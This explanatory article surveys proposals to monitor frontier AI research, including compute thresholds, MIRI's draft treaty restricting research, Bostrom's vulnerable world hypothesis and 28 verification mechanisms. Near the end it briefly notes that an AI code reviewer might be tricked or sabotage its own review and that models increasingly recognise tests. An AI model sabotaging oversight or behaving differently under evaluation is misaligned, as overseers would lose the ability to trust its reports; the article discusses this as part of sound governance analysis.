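# Monitoring frontier AI research: comprehensive regimes and the thresholds that limit them

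## What is monitored, and how monitoring regimes differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Monitoring frontier AI research means observing from outside who does that work, on which computers, by what methods and with what results. A government, or a body acting for several governments, would usually do the monitoring. Proposals range from a worldwide regime covering every relevant laboratory and researcher to a few reporting duties for the largest companies. Some critics want no special monitoring.

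Supporters of monitoring mainly fear that a single project could build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. They also worry about models that would help a small group make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Opponents fear that a state able to read researchers' code and question them about their ideas could abuse that power and delay useful science. Much of the argument depends on how developers build a model, because each stage leaves different evidence for outsiders to find.

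### How developers build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and a frontier model has hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, a program sets the weights automatically by running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them.

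The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they train a neural network on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine this model, for example by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests, and deploy it. A company may also deploy a model only internally, for its own purposes.

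Everything that changes the weights counts as training. Running a finished model, for instance to answer a question, is inference. The same chips can often do both, which makes inspection harder. According to the same experts, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during inference, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers.

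This list of stages leaves out most of the research. Before the final training run of a released model, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute (computing power) for research and development in 2024, and that under 10% of it went on the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. These are shares of spending, and chips tend to be idle more during experiments, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation performed. Three companies is a small sample, but final runs took a minority of spending at all of them, despite their very different sizes and locations in two countries.

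Inference also uses a large share of compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and development and half to inference. If the 2024 ratio still held, final training runs took only about a twentieth of the company's compute in 2025. Monitoring only those runs would miss most of what a frontier developer does with its chips.

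### Two units and a sense of scale

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total number of FLOP measures how much calculation went into training a model. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, equal to the speed of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. It can be used to compare how fast clusters of different chips can calculate.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that sixteen H100 chips would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, under realistic but optimistic assumptions. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same rate per chip, that run would take sixteen H100s roughly a thousand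 years and 100,000 H100s about two months. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

Both units need a rule for counting operations in different number formats, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips by their 8-bit speed. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by the 16-bit figure, and would measure a training run by whichever way of counting gives the higher total. Without such a rule, a developer could lower its declared total by changing the number format.

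### Research, training runs and finished models

A regime can monitor three things, the first of which is the training run. Large runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of expensive chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Monitoring can also cover the use of finished models. AI companies already do some of this, for example to catch users who seek help with biological weapons. It is demanding for an outside inspector, who would have to know of every running copy of the model, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They suggest security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre. This is no longer possible once a developer has published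 the weights for anyone to download.

A regime can also monitor research, including the ideas, code, experiments and people involved. A better training method may begin as a conversation and need only a few chips for its first test, yet it can reduce the compute that everyone needs afterwards, which the field calls algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, alone accounted for a 7.2-fold saving. Satellites and electricity meters will not reveal a discovery like that. To learn of it, an authority would have to talk to researchers, read their code or hear from a whistleblower.

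Most existing law on frontier models deals with training runs and finished models. The European Union's AI Act, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", and requires their providers to carry out evaluations. A threshold here means a stated level of compute, spending, revenue or capability below which a duty does not apply. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists capability tests, reports to the authorities and incident monitoring as the usual requirements once a model crosses such a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, similarly discusses disclosure, third-party assessment and a system for reporting harm after release.

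Suppose a researcher finds a way to train an existing model with a tenth of the compute. Under duties of this kind, there is normally nothing to report, because no model has crossed a threshold and no incident has happened. Whistleblower protection, which Bommasani and colleagues also favour, gives limited visibility into research because employees can report work that never became a product, but it depends on someone choosing to do so. The central dispute here is whether governments should go further and monitor research itself.

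### Four questions that tell regimes apart

Proposals for monitoring AI research can differ greatly in whom they monitor, what triggers the monitoring, what the monitor sees and what the monitor is allowed to do.

Monitoring regimes differ enormously in how many people they would observe. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, while people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions. Regimes also differ in what triggers monitoring. The trigger may be the compute used in a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this from a threshold on possessing computing infrastructure, which a developer could use for training or for inference. Other regimes would use a model's test results, a company's revenue or research budget, or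 the subject of the research, whatever its size.

A monitor's access can range from a summary written by the developer to the full training code and data. Its powers may be limited to asking questions and publishing the answers, or may also include halting a training run, forbidding a line of research and punishing those who continue it.

| Position | Whom it watches | What triggers it | What the watcher sees | What the watcher may do |
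|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive monitoring | All relevant researchers and owners of large chip clusters | The subject of the research; possession of chips; training compute | Code, data, chip use, researchers' work and employment | Refuse or halt training, ban research, penalise |
| Monitoring above a threshold | Developers of the largest or most capable models | Training compute or test results | Evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | Demand tests and precautions, penalise failures |
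| Monitoring from inside a few companies | A handful of leading developers | Revenue or research spending | Internal research and unreleased models | Report concerns; in stronger versions, delay or block work |
| No special monitoring of research | Nobody in advance | Evidence of harm or of a crime | What general law lets courts and regulators obtain | Enforce existing law |

The comprehensive row follows the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The draft still sets thresholds for computing, leaving training runs below 10²² FLOP free of oversight and allowing clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents to stay outside monitored facilities. The regime is comprehensive because its rules on research have no minimum size. They cover any work that would materially advance AI towards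 superintelligence or make it easier to cheat on the treaty, and they exempt applications such as medical diagnosis.

Breadth and depth also vary independently. An authority could keep a bare register of every AI laboratory in a country and know almost nothing about any of them, while an evaluator with an employee's access to one company might know a great deal about that company alone. Triggers and powers vary independently too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that compute should serve as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A crude measure is tolerable for that purpose, since a mistake only creates some unnecessary paperwork. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses the same measure to forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body approves, so a mistake in the threshold would have much more serious consequences.

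### From surveillance to compute, and back to research

Proposals to monitor AI research predate the current generation of models. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposed responses to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. MIRI first issued the survey as a technical report, and a journal published it in December 2014. One proposal was a system of review boards, modelled on those that oversee medical and social research at universities, which could supervise AGI projects, limit their funding or ban them. Another was international mass surveillance, for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a general argument. Some writers hoped that machines could do the inspecting and report only evidence of treaty violations. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted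 that large-scale surveillance was ethically problematic and faced "major political resistance", and they doubted that political opinion would support it for the sake of AGI risk alone. They thought the amount of surveillance needed would depend on how easily a project could stay secret, and that cutting-edge research tends to require investments that less elaborate methods might detect. They generally favoured regulation but were unsure which kind would work best.

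They also recorded the practical objection that nobody had found a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI. Training compute offered a rough one, and after 2022, as governments began to take general-purpose models seriously, much of the discussion moved to measuring and limiting it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early example, is a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but no one can confidently predict that in advance.

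Few people who worked on compute limits expected them to be sufficient for long. Scher and Thiergart used the size of a pre-training run as a proxy for danger, and warned that agreements might later have to focus on post-training or inference instead. A year later, Scher and new co-authors brought restrictions on research back into the plan, though they concede that these are "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that capability grows through both more compute and better methods, so a limit on compute alone would not stop progress from better methods.

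## The argument for monitoring AI research everywhere

The case for monitoring AI research of any size combines two arguments. The first is that some future invention may be too dangerous for a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or cooperate with each other. The second is that superintelligence is such an invention, and that limits on computing power would not prevent it for long.

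### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

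His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, which he says has three features. States cannot be nearly certain of preventing individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a small "apocalyptic residual" would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

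Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not try to prove it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could try to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stay silent he would have to tell them why. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the banned students would guess the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but only after a few cities had been destroyed, and it would never find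 them all.

Very few people want to destroy a city, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one in a million do and cannot be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, and in this scenario all of them would have the means to do it.

### From the hypothesis to the panopticon

Such a world might be made safe in four ways, and Bostrom thinks two of them offer little. Halting technological development altogether would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which he would consider a catastrophe in itself. He favours holding back particular dangerous lines of work while speeding up protective ones, but this only buys time if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon. Changing people's motives also offers little, because nobody knows how many people would have to be willing to use a given technology destructively for it to cause a disaster. That number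 could vary by several orders of magnitude, so halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

That leaves the two gaps in government. If individuals can cause mass destruction, states need to be able to intercept anyone who begins to prepare it. The world needs an institution that can stop states if they have strong reasons to do something devastating. Some technologies would call for both. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that declined to police its own citizens would endanger all the others.

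To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings in real time. When it detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total. He notes that he chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

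Bostrom lists a steep fall in crime and more trust between strangers among the benefits of comprehensive monitoring. His main argument is that such a system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. A government could therefore build the capacity early and leave most of it switched off. He also warns that the system could protect despots from rebellion, leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide and make everyone more guarded. A standby system would carry some of these dangers too, since whoever took power later could turn it on. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's use, but Bostrom leaves open how well they would work in practice.

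Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and says he has not weighed it against the reasons on the other side. Readers often miss this qualification. When a commenter objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the surveillance remedy, had made the panopticon sound like a plan, the critic conceded that some of the wording was sloppy. Bostrom's practical suggestions are much more modest, such as background checks and closer monitoring of scientists in certain biology laboratories. A regime for monitoring AI research would resemble these measures more than the panopticon.

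How far this argument applies to AI depends on who could build the dangerous system. In the glass-and-battery world, anyone can build the weapon. Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence only in a note, as a different kind of vulnerability. There, a few powerful actors have incentives to take risks that fall on everybody. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to prevent this, and Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could even worsen conflict between states. Mass surveillance would become relevant to AI if superintelligence became cheap enough for small groups to build, an outcome that much of MIRI's case is about preventing.

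### Why a limit on compute would not last

Scher and colleagues start from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues' case for their draft treaty requires only a weaker claim, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They are pessimistic themselves because training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can give the model a chosen goal by editing those weights or say with certainty how it will behave in situations unlike its training.

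If the danger is of this kind, stopping only some developers achieves little. By their estimate, a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

A limit on compute alone leaves developers free to advance through better algorithms, so the draft treaty covers research as well as training runs. A company that cannot add chips can also improve its training data. Scher and colleagues mention data only briefly, when they explain why models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable from year to year. They divide the danger from continued research into three parts.

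Steady gains in efficiency would gradually undermine a compute limit. If efficiency keeps improving threefold each year, the cluster that inspectors must be able to find will shrink by the same factor. After ten years, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take less than 10²² FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. Eventually, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

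Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone equaled around two years of progress at the average rate. A comparable advance, such as a way to get much more out of inference or a little extra training, could make a threshold obsolete with hardly any warning, whereas gradual progress gives governments time to notice and lower the threshold.

The argument also covers research outside deep learning, the approach based on many-layered neural networks that underlies today's frontier models. Another approach might need far less compute, in which case inspectors could miss it even if they monitored every large data centre. Present systems need much more data to learn than humans do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more efficient methods exist. But their remedy is weakest against this danger because, as they concede, such a project might involve only a few researchers and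 commonly available hardware.

The case for controlling research is partly a case against mass surveillance. To control research today, a government would have to keep track of some thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. If efficiency keeps improving, it may later have to choose between watching everybody's computer and giving up. In *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once consumer hardware is enough to train powerful AI, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would be more onerous and would also fail sooner. They accept that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about algorithms in private, and they expect some people would share results underground. They claim only that research would slow down a lot if it were illegal. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) expresses the same idea by comparing chips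 to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science.

The case for research controls is much stronger for the decades-long halt that MIRI wants to make possible than for a short pause. Over two years, a threefold annual gain comes to a factor of nine. Over twenty years it would come to more than three billion, which no threshold could offset. Progress might well slow under a treaty, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine caps with other tools, such as legal frameworks. MIRI's own publications vary on how much control of research is needed. In July 2025 Barnett, Scher and Abecassis wrote in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*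 that restricting algorithmic progress may be necessary, depending on how capable AI has become by the time of the halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty says that limits on large training runs "alone would be a solid start".

### Why not wait and pause later?

Scher and colleagues argue against preparing a halt and using it only when a dangerous system is close. They say nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so a government that waited for the right moment could easily miss it. They would rather set the limits too low. Yudkowsky and Soares, who would let individuals own perhaps eight unmonitored H100s, also defend low limits. In another answer on the book's website, they write that "everyone dies" if the limit is too high, while a limit set too low hampers a few people's interesting projects.

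Delay would also change what a government has to monitor. Before a dangerous model exists, the government only has to control training. Afterwards it must also control inference, which is much more intrusive. A model that could do a large share of AI research would be a particular problem, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. More chips would also spread around the world, and states that had grasped the military importance of superintelligence might start building secret facilities. Scher and colleagues think large secret facilities probably did not exist in 2025.

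This argument depends on when a halt begins, as Scher and colleagues partly acknowledge. They drafted the treaty on the view that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough that using them would substantially advance superintelligence. By November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own more capable successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If models are now near that point, the warning against waiting looks better founded than when MIRI published it. But the draft's lighter regime, which concentrates on training, may no longer be enough. A halt that began now would probably need more monitoring of inference, which an early start was supposed to avoid.

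Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is worse. That judgement rests on three premises about which informed people disagree.

### One project endangers everyone

The case for worldwide monitoring depends mainly on the premise that any actor who builds superintelligence threatens people everywhere. If that is true, one careless project can cancel out the restraint of all the others, and a monitoring regime with a gap might protect nobody.

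Amodei gives the best reply. He argues that the risk of disaster from AI development depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, the risk can become very small. On this view, a project's success is not dangerous in itself, and governments should concentrate on how the leading developers work. The reply is less reassuring about a careless developer, because good practice elsewhere does not make that developer careful. For that case, Amodei relies on well-built AI systems to help defend against badly built ones.

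The premise is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's account of why countries would sign. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government that understood the danger would want to race, because racing would be suicide. They allow that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But many experts cited by Scher and colleagues put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and a reckless government could still be tempted at those odds. Governments are least likely to agree to strict monitoring when they think the gamble might succeed, which is also when monitoring is most necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares would use force against a state that persisted, but this solves the problem only if the coalition is united and strong enough.

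The premise does not strictly require every country to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues in a post that partial adoption can work if the coalition controls the supply of advanced chips. A state with little compute would need many years of research before better algorithms made up for the shortage, and the coalition could use that time to detect and disrupt its project. This is a sensible answer for AI as people build it now, but it would not help much if one of the alternative approaches that worry Scher and colleagues needed few chips.

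### Defence cannot keep up

Scher and colleagues expect that societies won't be able to live with advanced AI as they usually do with dangerous technologies, by building defences and adapting. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to use and impractical to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while, for example if AI systems learn to break into power grids before anyone has secured them. Superintelligence might also produce new kinds of weapon, and a single one that nobody can defend against would be enough to make this approach fail.

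Amodei, by contrast, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for dealing with AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Bostrom similarly advises speeding up protective technologies, though he doubts that this alone can solve the problem. Amodei's argument is fairly persuasive when the threat is a person misusing a model, because defenders can often get access to equally good or better models and have far more resources than a criminal. It is weaker when the threat is an AI system that nobody controls, because the defending systems would have to be trustworthy, and the two sides disagree about whether developers can make them so. Neither view has been tested directly, since nobody has had to defend against a superintelligence.

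### Nobody can tell in advance which research is dangerous

Broad monitoring makes sense only if an authority often cannot recognise dangerous work beforehand. Otherwise, it could watch that work and leave everything else alone. Bostrom's urn metaphor assumes that danger can't be recognised in advance, because nobody sees a ball's colour until it is drawn. He admits that this is too simple and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour.

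The draft treaty restricts research on improving the training of general-purpose systems, training outside monitored facilities, and making better AI chips, but leaves specific applications free. There may be little need to monitor beyond these categories if experts can describe dangerous research well enough to write them. Otherwise, the next important discovery may fall outside them. For example, the transformer, introduced in 2017, came out of work mainly on machine translation, which an official could easily have classed as a specific application.

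Scher and colleagues would deal with this by letting a technical body redraw the categories as the field changes. That would help with ideas that spread slowly, but it might come too late for a sudden advance unless the authority was already watching neighbouring fields. This is why the draft extends interviews and employment checks to researchers in "adjacent areas". The worse experts are at predicting where danger will come from, the wider those areas have to be, and the harder it becomes to keep the restrictions as narrow as Scher and colleagues intend.

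### Whether a halt is possible or desirable

Someone could accept all three premises and still think a halt is the wrong response. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He heads a company that sells frontier models, so he has an obvious interest in the answer, though he also wants governments to slow the field down and place outside evaluators inside the leading companies.

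The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt by one country, but a weaker one to MIRI's proposal, which would bind both China and the United States and let each check on the other. It still raises doubts about whether such checks could ever be good enough. Scher and colleagues would keep existing AI services running and permit specialised research, but they admit that people would lose the benefits that more capable general systems could have provided. That loss would be serious for anyone whom a faster medical discovery might have saved.

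The two positions differ mainly on whether AI can be built safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't be. Scher and colleagues think that developers are not on track to solve the safety problem in time, and that a company that stopped on its own would only hand the lead to the next one.

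## What a comprehensive regime would do

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the fullest plan for the kind of halt that MIRI wants. Four of its fifteen articles deal with training runs and AI chips. Articles VIII, IX and X deal with research. They cover what signatory states must restrict, how they can check on each other, and where evidence of cheating would come from.

Two bodies would run the regime. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, and either council member could veto its decisions. The technical body's Research Controls division would decide what researchers may do, and every signatory would send a representative to that division.

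### What the treaty would restrict

Article VIII names four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it;
- methods of spreading training across many sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the compute limits;
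- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chips are on the list because a data centre with more efficient chips needs less electricity and is easier to hide. A new way of making chips could also bypass the few factories that inspectors can watch today.

The Research Controls division sorts all of this work into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but the state must monitor it and let the division review it. Banned research must stop, and no signatory may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. The list is long because a company in one country could hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and the draft makes each state responsible for its own part.

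The draft does not specify which research belongs in which class. According to its notes, a ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. The article itself is much narrower, because it includes the qualifiers "significantly" and "dramatically". If the classes followed the notes, little work on general-purpose training would be left in the controlled class. In an emergency, the Director-General could also change the boundaries for up to thirty days without the council's approval. A laboratory might therefore start a lawful project and have to abandon it a month later.

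The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, and says states should encourage it. The exemption holds only if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Improving a tumour detector with more scans is exempt, but improving it with a new training method may not be, because the same method might improve a chatbot.

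How many people the treaty affects depends heavily on its wording. Another version on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or make their development, deployment or use more efficient. It also covers training methods for consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, with no exemption for applications. A student who found a cheaper way to run an existing chatbot would be doing restricted research under this version, but probably not under the fuller draft.

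### Watching the people who could do it

Article IX requires each state to assign a domestic agency to get to know the researchers and organisations working close to the restricted areas and explain the rules to them. The agency must also punish violations in proportion to their severity and run a secure channel for people to report accidental restricted discoveries without spreading them. The draft doesn't specify penalties, but Scher and colleagues say they may need to be severe.

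Since neither the United States nor China would rely on the word of the other's agency, the article also suggests international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring areas, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work, and place permanent auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories that have switched to permitted work. The draft lists all three as options, and the Research Controls division would choose among them.

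Employment records could help reveal secret research programmes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that so few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. But he expects tracking researchers to fail if they move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open its classified research, even if it has nothing to hide.

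How intrusive all this would be depends on how many people count as close to the restricted areas. Scher and colleagues estimate several groups:

| Group | Estimated size | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; the head of one laboratory would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Six published lists of contributors, 2,708 names in total, raised to allow for companies that publish none |
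| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts, including many people who design no chips |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a site for sharing models, students of a popular online course, numbers of software developers |

These figures are rough. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) put the technical staff at only 1,000 or 2,000 and a wider group that included hardware companies at about 100,000.

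Suppose officials interviewed everyone in a group once a year, over 250 working days. The 5,000 company staff would require 20 interviews a day, which a modest office could manage. The 70,000 conference attendees would require 280 a day, and ten million people with basic skills would require 40,000. No one proposes monitoring that last group, but a rule about "adjacent areas" could easily cover most of the conference attendees, including doctoral students who have never worked on a frontier model.

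### Informants, intelligence and inspections

Article X mainly addresses undeclared violations. It relies first on states' existing intelligence services. Signatories promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, or hide their activities from it. The technical body collects what states choose to share and passes everything it receives to the United States and China, which also each run their own verification effort.

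The second source is whistleblowers. The article protects employees, suppliers, officials and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with family members put at risk by the report. States must prevent retaliation, and confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports become void. Informants can use anonymous channels, and signatories must offer them and their families asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a secret project will fear superintelligence and want to report the project. Paying whistleblowers is another option they raise, though some governments might see it as paying citizens to betray their country.

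Third, a state can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the council calls for one, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country can be required to accept at most twenty of these inspections a year, unless the council changes that limit.

The inspection power has a serious gap because the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. A refusal would look suspicious and might lead to a dispute, but it would still keep inspectors out. The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives states no right to refuse. The two countries most able to build superintelligence would therefore have more protection from surprise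 inspections than the convention's members do.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

The treaty leaves most of the methods to be worked out later, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government running a secret project with good security, a well-known company that mostly obeys the law, and a few academics or other researchers with modest resources, perhaps driven by ideology. He does not try to settle which research a treaty should ban.

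The first group of eight mechanisms is for finding covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from the monitoring authority. Scher puts whistleblowers first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower can reveal a project that leaves no outward trace. But someone inside has to object and find a safe way to say so, and a government would presumably choose staff who are unlikely to do that.

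Intelligence services can look for secret projects from outside. They might intercept messages, notice payments for rented chips, or spot a group of specialists being hired. They have searched for secret weapons programmes in similar ways, but Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

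Inspectors can follow up a suspicion with interviews and searches. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they may already interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviewees can lie, and lie detectors are little help because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Searching computers and files is more promising, because researchers usually write down their ideas and results. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants to prevent both lax domestic policing and foreign overreach. Scher notes that no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so there is little experience of how such searches work between rival governments.

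The twelve mechanisms in the second group are for organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities. The leading method is automated code review, in which an AI program reads an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Software companies already use similar tools to look for bugs. The inspectors would see far less than if they read the code themselves, but they would need to know that the program had checked everything, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not itself sabotaging the review, and each of these is hard to guarantee.

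Full-time auditors could see things that never appear in code, such as meetings and informal conversations. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. At AI companies, however, auditors from a rival country would threaten commercial and military secrets. Requiring organisations to keep records and hand some over on request would be cheaper but would give weaker evidence. Monitoring software on work computers would capture some of what these records miss. To stop researchers from using other devices, an authority might make them work in secure rooms without their phones, as some government employees already do.

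A project would be reviewed at its beginning and end. Organisations could register their plans before starting controlled research, much as American researchers do before studies on human subjects. Registration mainly prevents people from breaking the rules by accident, and stops deliberate violators from claiming they did so by accident. Because it is hard to predict where research will lead, the authority would also check before publication whether the results fell into a banned area. American law already allows the government to keep some patent applications secret for national security. Many computer scientists share their code publicly while still working on it, and would have to stop doing so in the restricted areas.

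The authority could also test an organisation's models. If a model were much more capable than its declared compute and methods could explain, the organisation might have used banned research. This would be a reason to investigate but not proof, since nobody can accurately predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and models are becoming better at recognising tests.

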